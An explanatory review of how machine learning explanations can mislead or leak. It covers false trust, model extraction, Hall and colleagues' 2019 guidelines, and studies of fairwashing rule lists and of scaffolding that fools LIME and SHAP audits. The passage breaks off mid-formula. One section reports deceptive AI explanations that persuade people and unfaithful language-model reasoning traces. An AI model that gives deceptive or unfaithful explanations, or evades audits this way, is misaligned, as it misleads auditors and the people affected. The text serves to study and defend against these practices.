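# How explanations of machine learning models can be misused: false trust, model theft, and the guidelines proposed against them

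## What a model explanation is and what it discloses

A machine learning model is a function fitted to past examples that produces an output, such as a credit score or a diagnosis, for a new case. The most accurate models often combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, so nobody can tell from inspecting them why they produced a particular output. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanations, which are accounts, produced after training, of a model's behaviour or of a single prediction. Banks use them to document and check credit models, and lenders in the United States that make decisions by machine learning need them to give rejected applicants the reasons the law requires. But explanations can also do harm by leading people to trust a model that doesn't deserve it, or by giving outsiders enough information to copy the model or recover personal data.

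### The prediction service and its callers

Research on these harms mostly assumes a prediction service, in which a company trains a model f, keeps its parameters secret and lets other people send it inputs. For an input x, the service returns an output, which may be a full score or only a decision. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They write the output as o(x) and the accompanying explanation as e(x). The explaining method computes e(x) from the model, the input and anything else it needs, such as a sample of background data. An outsider who has never seen the parameters may still learn a good deal about them from e(x).

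Developers use explanations to find errors before a model goes into service, and auditors use them to check a model against rules on discrimination or security. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three needs of people subject to a decision: to understand why it was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what they could change to get a better result next time. The paper also notes that companies hesitate to give explanations because these may disclose trade secrets, violate other people's privacy, or help applicants game the system.

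An attacker can pose as any of these recipients, since a thief with an account sends the same kind of query as a customer. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to identify three roles: the caller who sends the query, the data subject whose record the explanation concerns, and the adversary. One person may hold all three roles, but an adversary who intercepts another customer's explanation report never queried the service about that record, so a limit on queries cannot prevent the interception.

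### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Consider a lender that scores each applicant with the formula

score = 2 · income − 3 · debt − 1

and approves the loan if the score is positive. Income and debt are in standardised units, so that 0 stands for the average applicant and 1 for one standard deviation above the average. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 2, or (1, 2) for short, gets 2 − 6 − 1 = −5, and the lender declines.

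This formula is an interpretable model because a person can read its structure and work out any decision from it. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) counts linear models, decision trees, rule lists and constrained versions of more complex models as interpretable, and treats interpretability as a matter of degree. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) says, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". But the lender keeps the formula secret, so the applicant, like someone facing a neural network, depends on whatever explanation the lender chooses to release.

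### Explanations of one decision

The simplest explanation is the gradient, ∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_M), which lists the rate at which the output changes with each of the M features. For the applicant at (1, 2) the gradient is (2, −3), so each extra unit of income adds 2 to the score and each extra unit of debt subtracts 3. For images, researchers display the gradient as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the largest rates. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere and equals its weights. In a neural network the gradient changes from one input to the next, so a single gradient discloses only the local slope. Computing a gradient requires a differentiable model, which excludes ordinary decision trees.

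LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, works with any model that accepts queries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built it in three steps. The method perturbs the input, creating many variants z that lack some parts of the original (a few words of a text, or patches of an image), and asks the model for f(z). It weights each variant by its closeness to the original, with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. It then fits a simple model g, usually a linear one with only a few non-zero coefficients, by minimising

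Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here z′ records which parts of the input are present, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

In the loan example, suppose a missing feature takes its average value of zero. The lender's model then gives −5 with both features present, −7 without income, 1 without debt and −1 without either. A linear fit with an intercept reproduces all four numbers: it starts at −1, adds 2 if income is present and subtracts 6 if debt is present. The fit is perfect only because the lender's formula is a sum. When f is curved, g can at best match it near x, which Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity. They warn that a feature may matter a great deal near one input but little across the model as a whole. The recipient of the explanation ends up with a small working model of the region around one case.

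Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. In an explanation the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Let v(S) be the output one would expect knowing only the features in a set S, and let F be the set of all M features. The value for feature i is

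φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out i. The factorials average the feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could arrive. For the loan applicant there are two orders. If income arrives first, it moves the expected score from the base of −1 up to 1, and debt then moves it down to −5. If debt arrives first, the score drops to −7 and income brings it back to −5. Income contributes 2 and debt −6 in both orders, so the Shapley values are (2, −6), and together with the base of −1 they add up to the score.

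Lundberg and Lee named a family of methods that compute or estimate these values SHAP. They considered all explanations that assign each feature a number and sum the numbers, including LIME with a linear g. They set three conditions for such explanations. The numbers must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must receive zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number must not fall. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three conditions. Their Kernel SHAP obtains the values as LIME does, by regression on perturbed inputs, but replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with ones derived from the theorem. Tree SHAP, a later variant, works through the branches of the trained trees, so it needs no second model.

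*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of such methods (2026), stresses that the theorem holds only for a fixed v and does not settle which v to use. In the calculation above, knowing the applicant's income did not change the expected debt. If income and debt instead follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and v takes the correlation into account, a debt of 2 leads one to expect an income of 1, so learning the actual income adds nothing. The Shapley values become (0.25, −4.25). They still sum to the same score from the same base, and each set of values is correct under its own assumption, but the applicant would conclude from the first that income helped substantially and from the second that it hardly counted.

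A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up the score and gives a nearby input that would have received a different decision. The illustration in Wachter and colleagues is a person who learns that an income of £45,000, in place of £30,000, would have secured the loan. To find such a point they hold the model fixed and search for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

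where y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. In practice they raise λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual for the applicant at (1, 2) is about (1.77, 0.85). The score there is zero, so moving slightly further in the same direction brings approval. The change, 0.77 more income and 1.15 less debt, follows the direction of the gradient, in the ratio 2 to −3. The recipient therefore learns where the boundary between approval and refusal lies and, because the distance is straight-line, its orientation.

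The choice of distance measure changes the advice. Wachter and colleagues prefer to divide the absolute change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and add up the results, because this tends to leave most features unchanged. If income and debt have the same spread, this measure gives the applicant the counterfactual (1, 0.33), which cuts debt and leaves income unchanged. They compared distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance examination score. Squared straight-line distance changed every variable and assigned fractional values to race. Their preferred measure, with race restricted to its two permitted values, changed only the examination score for three of the five students in their illustration. For the other two, whom the dataset labels black, it also changed race, which showed that the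 network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part.

### Explanations of a whole model

A partial dependence curve shows how the average output moves with one feature. The analyst sets that feature to a value v in every record of a dataset, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the outputs:

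PD(v) = (1/N) · Σᵢ f(v, other features of record i)

Repeating this for many values of v traces the curve. For income in the loan model, the curve is the line 2 · income − 1, because debt averages out to zero. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves use the same calculation without the averaging, which gives one curve for each record. The curve for the applicant with a debt of 2 is 2 · income − 7. Every other applicant's curve is parallel to it, as happens whenever a feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features.

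When features interact, the average shown by a partial dependence curve can hide what the model does. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), which introduced ICE curves, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues simulated 1,000 records in which the outcome rises steeply with one variable if another is positive or zero, and falls just as steeply if it is negative. They trained a boosted tree model on the data. Its partial dependence curve was almost flat, as if the first variable did not matter, while the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group. Both kinds of curve disclose the model's response over a feature's whole range, whereas a gradient describes it at only one point. ICE curves also disclose how the model treats particular records.

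These curves, like gradients and Tree SHAP, are direct explanations, which an analyst computes from the trained model itself. A global surrogate is a second, simpler model that imitates the original. To build one, the analyst collects inputs X, runs the original model on them to get the outputs f(X), and trains the surrogate h, often a shallow decision tree, on the pairs (X, f(X)). The training doesn't use the true outcomes, because h has to imitate the original model, including its mistakes. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes Trepan, a method from the 1990s that queries a neural network and grows a tree to imitate it, estimating how closely the two agree as the tree grows.

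That agreement is called fidelity, and it is measured as the share of inputs on which the surrogate model gives the same output as the original. Take the surrogate rule "approve if debt is below average" and five applicants, at (1, 2), (0, −1), (2, 0.5), (−1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). The lender approves the second and third, while the rule approves the second and fourth. They agree on three of the five, so fidelity is 60 per cent. Another five applicants could give a very different figure, so a fidelity figure means little unless the inputs are also known. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, since a surrogate can perfectly imitate a bad model. For numerical outputs, Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, recommends error measures such as R² and advises against trusting any surrogate tree without them, because there are few theoretical guarantees that the tree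 matches the model.

### One procedure for explaining and for stealing

Someone who wants to steal a model can copy it in the same way, by sending inputs to the service, recording the outputs and training a copy on the pairs. Security researchers call this theft "model extraction", while *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses the term for building an explanatory decision tree. The paper's algorithm actively chooses new inputs to label with the original model, so that the tree does not overfit a small sample. An attacker with a limited number of queries also needs to choose them well. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) gives "model extraction" as another name for a global surrogate model and relates it to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Explainers and thieves both measure their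 success by fidelity.

A surrogate model built to explain another model gives up some fidelity to stay readable, whereas a stolen copy can be as complex as the original. Whoever builds the surrogate usually has the owner's consent, but not always. Hall and colleagues point out that outsiders can use surrogate models to look for bias in proprietary systems. As evidence that this is possible, they cite the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of criminal risk scores, while acknowledging that others have criticised its analysis. Such an audit and a theft may look alike to the service's operator, so a defence that blocks one is likely to obstruct the other.

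### The four guidelines of 2019

Hall and Gill worked at H2O.ai, a company that sells machine learning software with explanation tools built in, and Schmidt at BLDS, a firm in Philadelphia. They presented their proposal at a workshop on robust AI in financial services at NeurIPS 2019, one of the field's main conferences, and addressed practitioners, with examples mostly from consumer lending. American lenders already had to justify refusals under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so the authors took the use of explanations as given and asked how to keep it responsible. Their four guidelines read:

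1. "Use explanations to enable understanding", which leaves the question of whether a model deserves trust mainly to other tests.
2. "Learn how explainable ML is used for nefarious purposes", so that practitioners can recognise both the disguise of harmful models and the theft of models and data.
3. "Augment surrogate models with direct explanations", because a surrogate model is usually only a rough approximation of the original.
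4. "Use highly interpretable mechanisms for life- or mission-critical ML", that is, for decisions that alter lives or carry high value.

Much of this was already in Hall's earlier paper, which separated understanding from trust, recommended using several explanation techniques side by side and favoured interpretable models for critical decisions. Its caution about misuse became a guideline in the 2019 text, which includes short, reproducible examples on simulated data and a public credit card dataset to support its advice. The 2019 text does not test whether organisations that follow the guidelines avoid harm, so the evidence for each guideline has to come largely from other people's experiments.

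### Too little truth and too much

A misleading explanation leads people to rely on a model without good reason. This can happen by accident, as when an analyst trusts a partial dependence curve that is flat only because it averages two opposite effects. It can also be deliberate. For example, a lender whose model penalises certain neighbourhoods could publish a surrogate rule that mentions only income and debt but still matches most of the model's decisions. Researchers call it fairwashing when someone uses a misleading explanation to present an unfair model as fair.

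An accurate explanation that reveals too much harms the owner of the model and the people in its data. If the lender returns the score of −5 along with the gradient (2, −3), the applicant can work out the remaining constant, −1, and so obtain the entire formula from one query. Of the 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues review, 13 concern copying models. The others concern inferring whether a person's record was in the training data or reconstructing private records, and one study covers both copying and inferring membership. Many of these attacks would partly succeed on predictions alone, so the harm due to the explanation is its marginal leakage, which is how much better an attack does with the explanation than without it. Both problems also arise when language models display a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that precedes an answer.

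A single explanation can both create false trust and help someone steal the model, so withholding information does not simply trade one harm for the other. In the experiment by Wachter and colleagues, one law student, whom the dataset labels white, would read only that an exam score of 34.9 would have produced an average prediction. That explanation does not reveal that the network also uses race, but it gives an attacker a precise point at which the network's output crosses the average.

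## Understanding a model versus trusting it

The first of the four guidelines is that practitioners should use explanations to understand a model and base their trust on something else. Hall and colleagues argue that understanding and trust can each exist without the other. Someone can understand how a model reaches its outputs and conclude that nobody should use it, and a company can rely on a model for years without knowing how it works. They give a finance example of each.

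### A credit model that leans on one feature

In the first example, Hall and colleagues trained a gradient boosting machine on the public credit card dataset to predict default. This kind of model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. Shapley values, combined over many customers, showed that the model relied heavily on PAY_0, the status of the customer's most recent repayment. That explanation is accurate, but we can't tell from it alone whether the reliance is a mistake, since a missed payment is a plausible sign of financial trouble.

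To find out where the model went wrong, they looked at its residuals, which measure how far each prediction was from what happened. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the deviance residual is

r = sign(y − p) · √(−2 · [y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)])

where y is 1 if the customer defaulted and 0 if not, and p is the predicted probability of default. A customer with a predicted risk of 10 per cent gets a residual of −0.46 after paying and 2.15 after defaulting. A customer with a predicted risk of 80 per cent who pays after all gets −1.79.

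The credit model's residuals showed a pattern when plotted against PAY_0, the status of a customer's latest payment. Many customers whose latest payment was on time had large positive residuals because they defaulted after the model rated them safe, while many whose latest payment was late had large negative residuals because they paid when the model had predicted default. Hall and colleagues conclude that the model is explainable but probably not trustworthy.

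The residuals support that conclusion less firmly than the plot may suggest. Even a perfectly calibrated model produces some large residuals. Of the customers it gives a 10 per cent chance of default, one in ten will default, and each of them will have a residual of 2.15. To prove that the model gives PAY_0 too much weight, an analyst would need a second model that relies more on other features and predicts these customers better. Still, a lender can see from the plot which customers the model gets wrong, and from the Shapley values which feature led to the errors. The conclusion drew on both methods, so the distinction between tools for understanding and tools for trust is less clear in the example than in the guideline.

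### Fraud detection and the value of a track record

Fraud detection is an example of the opposite, trusting a model without understanding it. Financial companies used neural networks to spot fraudulent transactions years before reliable explanation methods were widely available. According to Hall and colleagues, the companies trusted these networks when they performed well, although nobody could explain them by today's standards. The paper cites a 1998 patent and gives no error rates, so the example illustrates the idea without proving it.

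Fraud detection suits this kind of trust because customers usually soon tell the bank whether a suspicious payment was genuine, so evidence about the model builds up quickly. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The same period of use therefore justifies less confidence in a credit model than in a fraud model.

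### Why the guideline assigns trust to tests

Hall and colleagues want trust to come from debugging and bias testing. They use "debugging" to cover residual analysis, security audits, "what if" changes to the inputs and automated checks on the model's behaviour, as well as fixing any problems these reveal. They write that explanations also tend to raise trust, but as a side effect, when people find them acceptable.

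Their bias test uses a second model trained on the same credit card data. This model is monotonically constrained, meaning the analyst fixes the direction in which a feature may move the prediction. For example, a longer payment delay can never lower the predicted risk. They compared women with men on two measures.

The adverse impact ratio divides the share of women who receive the favourable outcome by the share of men who do. For this model, it was 0.8869. At that ratio, a lender that approved 80 of every 100 men would approve about 71 of every 100 women. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a cause for concern, so the model passes.

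The false omissions rate is the share of people predicted to repay who then default. The women's rate was 0.7866 times the men's, so if 15 of every 100 men the model rated safe defaulted, about 12 of every 100 women it rated safe would. Hall and colleagues infer that men may be getting credit they cannot repay, possibly at the expense of women who could. They suggest slightly raising the model's decision cutoff to remedy this.

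The second finding is weaker than the first. It misses the 0.8 threshold by little more than 0.01, and Hall and colleagues acknowledge that American courts and regulators often do not apply the four-fifths rule to measures other than the adverse impact ratio. If women in the data default less often than men, a single cutoff can also leave fewer defaulters among the approved women, even when the model treats no woman more harshly than a man of equal risk. This kind of test can show a disparity, but someone still has to judge whether it is unfair.

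Even so, feature attributions alone would probably not have revealed either number. American lending law bars credit models from using sex or race, so a list of attributions has no entry for either. Research on fairwashing has found that even when a model does use such attributes, an explanation may not show the bias. Hall and colleagues therefore test for bias first and use explanations afterwards. For instance, averaging the Shapley values separately for women and men can show which features lower women's results.

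### The case for explanations as grounds for trust

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME's explanations to help people decide whether to trust a prediction enough to act on it and, separately, whether to trust a model to behave reasonably once deployed. The first guideline plays down this purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people know things a test dataset cannot reveal. For example, if patients' identification numbers happen to correlate with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data, the model's measured accuracy will look excellent, but a doctor who sees the identification number listed as a reason for the diagnosis will know that something is wrong.

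"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, describes a model that sorted internet newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the model's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the original test, at 88.6 per cent, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0 per cent. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong model. Crowd workers without training in machine learning were good at picking the right one after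 seeing explanations of a few posts from each.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured trust directly in a smaller experiment. They trained a deliberately bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME explanations of the same predictions, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

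The explanations succeeded in both experiments, but each model had a flaw that any viewer could recognise once the explanation revealed it. The wolf experiment had no separate control group, so a second look at the same pictures may account for part of the change. Ribeiro and colleagues also didn't test whether explanations lead people to accept a bad model whose reasons look sensible, or to reject a good one that uses an odd but valid cue. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's explanations are themselves uncertain because they depend on a sample of perturbed inputs.

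### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer definitions that allow for both views. In their account, trusting a model means believing that it will keep to some contract and accepting the risk that it won't. The contract has to be explicit, because someone may reasonably trust a credit model to rank applicants by risk but not to treat women and men alike. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness.

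Their test for that cause is a thought experiment about intervention. Suppose a user trusts a medical tool because it has an attractive screen layout. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good layouts and good models, so an attractive layout may well go with an accurate model. But if somebody secretly made the model worse without changing the layout, the user would trust the tool just as much, so the trust was never warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) separates warranted trust from appropriate trust, since this user may, by luck, place the right amount of trust in a good tool.

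Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways trust in a model can become warranted. Extrinsic trust is based on how the model behaves, for instance on a test set or in use, and is only as good as the match between the test and future cases. Intrinsic trust is based on the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model actually reasons, and that reasoning must match what the user already believes good reasoning to be. A layperson who has no view on how an expert task should be done can't gain intrinsic trust, no matter how simple the model is.

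The fraud networks earned extrinsic trust. The students in the wolf experiment showed what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted distrust, because a real defect made them lose confidence in the model. The credit model's reliance on PAY_0 may also warrant distrust. On these definitions, Hall and colleagues are right that an explanation alone does not justify trust, and Ribeiro and colleagues are right that it can give a reason for trust or distrust. In practice, trust is warranted when a model's tested behaviour justifies relying on it, and an explanation can help by showing what to test.

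The definitions cannot settle how people respond to explanations in practice. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people want interpretable models for diverse and sometimes conflicting reasons. A company that wants customers to accept its system and an engineer who wants to find its errors may both ask for explanations "for trust". To distinguish greater acceptance from a better ability to spot errors, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If explanations work as the engineer hopes, people should rely more on correct outputs and less on wrong ones.

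### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked for the difference between understanding a model and trusting it in decisions that a person and an AI system make together. Earlier experiments had found that explanations improved joint decisions, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team.

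Simple arithmetic shows why such a result is hard to interpret. Take a yes-or-no task in which the AI is right with probability q. The person accepts correct advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b, and rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer. The team's accuracy is then

q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − b)

If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time (q = 0.9) and the person accepts 80 per cent of its correct answers (a = 0.8) and 60 per cent of its wrong ones (b = 0.6), the team is right 76 per cent of the time. If an explanation persuades the person to accept everything, a and b both become 1 and the team's accuracy rises to 90 per cent, although the person has stopped judging the advice. Blind acceptance cannot make the team more accurate than the AI. To do better, the person must keep accepting its correct answers while rejecting enough of the wrong ones.

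Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants on three datasets. In some cases, a person and the AI working together were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so both a and b in the formula rose.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's full formula, while others saw only its predictions. Because the formula is the model itself, the results can't be explained by a poor approximation of it. In three of the experiments, the model used either eight features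 or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Both versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so almost any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

People who saw the two-feature formula could predict the model's output best, so they understood it better. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better on average by copying them. To test whether understanding helped people catch errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. The results for this apartment varied across the experiments.

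| Experiment | Participants | What was distinctive | Effect of showing the formula on people's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants first made their own estimates | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | No message about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections (p < 0.001) |
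| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd combination of rooms | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. The third and fourth experiments fit that account, since the disadvantage disappeared when people had already considered the apartment on its own or had a prompt to do so. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula also did worst on the ordinary apartments. The results show that a completely faithful explanation may not help people notice an error, even when they demonstrably understand it. The experiments covered only laypeople, one kind of model and very few unusual cases, so they don't show that transparency generally impairs judgement.

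Participants in these experiments received a flat fee and lost nothing if their estimates were bad. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires risk, and by that standard such studies measure reliance rather than trust in the full sense. People with money or health at stake might examine the model more carefully.

### Data scientists and their tools

Professional training offers some protection, but less than one might expect. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about problems they met in their work, then planted these problems in a dataset on incomes. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the people earning more than $50,000 with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made the model's predicted incomes jump at 38. They gave 11 people at a large technology company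 the data, a trained model and one of two tools. Some had a package that displays SHAP values for a boosted-tree model. The others had a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that fits a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves up.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 noticed the age problem, and only one noticed that three names for federal employment meant the same thing. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38, could not explain it, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Several gave the tool the benefit of the doubt because it was publicly available and popular.

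Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw genuine charts. The rest saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names to make the least important features appear the most important. The false charts reduced respondents' confidence that the model was reasonable, so people were not reacting merely to the presence of a chart. But the false charts had no detectable effect on how ready respondents thought the model was for deployment, or on how many voiced suspicion. Across all groups, only 18.3 per cent rated the model's readiness low, and 14.2 per cent were neutral. Fewer than 6 per cent could accurately say what the scores in the charts represented.

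Respondents with more experience of machine learning, and those who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model. This analysis was exploratory, but it supports the first guideline's emphasis on understanding. Users of the additive model read their charts more accurately than users of SHAP and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were false. However, neither tool prevented people from recommending a model with planted faults.

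Kaur and colleagues found that participants used the charts to explain away suspicious patterns. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an illusion of understanding, in which people wrongly believe they understand a model. It gives the example of a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation matches what the doctor already believes, even though the way the model actually works does not.

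### Explanations that a language model writes

The explanations discussed so far come from a defined calculation on a model's outputs or structure. A language model can also write fluent reasons for its answers, as easily for a false answer as for a true one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) measured how people respond to such explanations. In a preregistered online experiment, 1,192 participants made 23,840 judgements. Each participant judged either trivia items or news headlines and received an AI system's verdicts either with or without explanations. All participants received both honest and deceptive feedback.

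Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than deceptive verdicts without explanations did, and more than honest explanations did. This may be partly because a deceptive explanation can use whatever sounds best, while an honest one is limited to the real reasons. The result is worse for trust than that of Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

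A language model's reasons can also mislead when nobody intends deception. The model generates its stated reasoning as text, just as it generates the answer, with no guarantee that the reasoning describes what produced the answer. Martens and colleagues call an explanation unfaithful when it is inconsistent with the model, as when a lender's system cites an applicant's stable employment although the model never uses it. A reader cannot detect this from the text alone, but an experimenter can look for it by planting a hint in the question, selecting the cases where the hint changes the answer, and counting how often the stated reasoning mentions it. Reasoning that omits a hint that changed the answer does not meet the first condition for intrinsic trust, which is an understanding of how the model really reasons.

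### Conditions under which explanations help

Explanations help most when they point to something that the recipient can check more easily than the whole answer. The students only had to see that the neural network was relying on snow, not work out how it classifies animals. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a doctor who supports a claim by citing respected studies. The listener can confirm that the studies are respected and agree with the doctor without understanding them. Similarly, a language model's answer that points to a passage in a document is more useful than an equally fluent answer without one, provided that the reader looks up the passage.

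An explanation of a credit decision lets people check only part of it. If the explanation attributes a refusal to high debt, the applicant can compare the debt on file with the true figure and have a mistake corrected. But neither the applicant nor the loan officer can tell from the explanation whether debt deserves the weight the model gives it, or whether this applicant would have repaid. Those questions concern outcomes across many borrowers, so answering them requires the residual analysis and bias tests that Hall and colleagues recommend.

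It also matters when people see a model's details and what they use them for. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's details until someone requests them. The formula was useful to the researchers themselves, who were looking for a failure in the model rather than trying to price an apartment as the participants were. Because they could read the coefficient for bathrooms, they knew in advance that an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms would expose the model's weakness, which would have been much harder to work out from predictions alone.

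## Explanations made to hide what a model does

A company that has to explain its model may have reasons to mislead. If a lender's model discriminates, for example, a rejected applicant could use an accurate explanation as evidence in a lawsuit. The lender has considerable freedom in producing post-hoc explanations, because it chooses the method, the settings and often the simpler model that stands in for the original. From 2019 onwards, researchers built several kinds of deceptive explanation to find out how easily a company could mislead people, and then looked for ways customers and auditors could detect the deception.

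### Searching for a rule list that looks fair

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagine a company whose model's decisions have drawn complaints from a group of people. The company wants to explain the model to them with a rule list, a short sequence of if-then rules. The list has to match the model's decisions for most of these people, but it should treat women and men, or black and white people, more equally than the model does.

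The paper's algorithm, LaundryML, first records the model's decision for everyone in the group. It then looks for the rule list that minimises

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · K

Disagreement, which equals one minus fidelity, is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different outputs. Unfairness is the difference between the rates at which the list gives the two groups a positive prediction. K is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each rule. The company sets β between 0, where unfairness has no weight, and 1, where fidelity has no weight.

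Suppose an honest list disagrees with the model on 5 per cent of people and has an unfairness of 0.13, while a misleading list of the same length disagrees on 9 per cent and has an unfairness of 0.06. The list with the lower score wins. With β at 0, the honest list scores 0.05 and the misleading list 0.09, so the honest list wins. With β at 0.5, the scores are 0.09 and 0.075, so the misleading list wins. LaundryML then forbids one condition of the winning list at a time and searches again, which gives the company many lists to choose from.

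Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. One predicted whether people in the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, earned more than $50,000. The other predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years, using data ProPublica gathered for its investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. For each model, they picked the rule list with the highest fidelity among those with no more than half the model's unfairness. On the Adult data, the gap between women and men was 0.13 for the model and 0.058 for the rule list, which agreed with the model on 90.8 per cent of people. On the COMPAS data, the racial gap was 0.17 for the model and 0.080 for the rule list, which had a fidelity of 74.8 per cent. An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence placed gender second in the Adult model and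 last in its rule list. It placed race fifth in the COMPAS model and thirteenth in its rule list.

The COMPAS result is the weaker of the two, since an auditor who compared the list with the model would find that they disagree on one defendant in four. The Adult figure also needs a baseline, because a list that gives everyone the same prediction has no unfairness, and its fidelity equals the share of people who receive the model's more common output. If the model predicted a low income for 80 per cent of people, for example, that list would have 80 per cent fidelity.

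A company can hide unfairness more easily when it answers complaints one at a time, because each list has to match only one decision. Aïvodji and colleagues searched for a separate list for each of 2,634 women whom the Adult model had rejected, measuring unfairness only among the people most similar to her. At β = 0.9, they found a list for every woman, each giving the same decision as the model and showing zero unfairness among those similar people. For each of 285 black defendants in the COMPAS data, they found a list at most half as unfair as the model.

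Applying a tailored list to new people may not expose it. Aïvodji and colleagues found slightly lower fidelity outside the group for which they had built the list. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) showed that such explanations can also rationalise a model's later decisions, and even those of other models whose predictions were not used in the search. They conclude that detection will be difficult in practice.

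### Scaffolding around LIME and SHAP

With LaundryML, the company supplies the explanation. An auditor who can query the model might instead run LIME or Kernel SHAP independently, but the owner can design the model to mislead these methods too. Both methods query the model with altered inputs, many of which do not resemble real people. If a method changes the age on a record to 22 but leaves 30 years of employment in place, a classifier can easily learn to tell the result from a genuine record.

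Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used such a classifier to build what they call a scaffolding around a discriminatory model f. The combined model is

m(x) = f(x), if x looks like a real record
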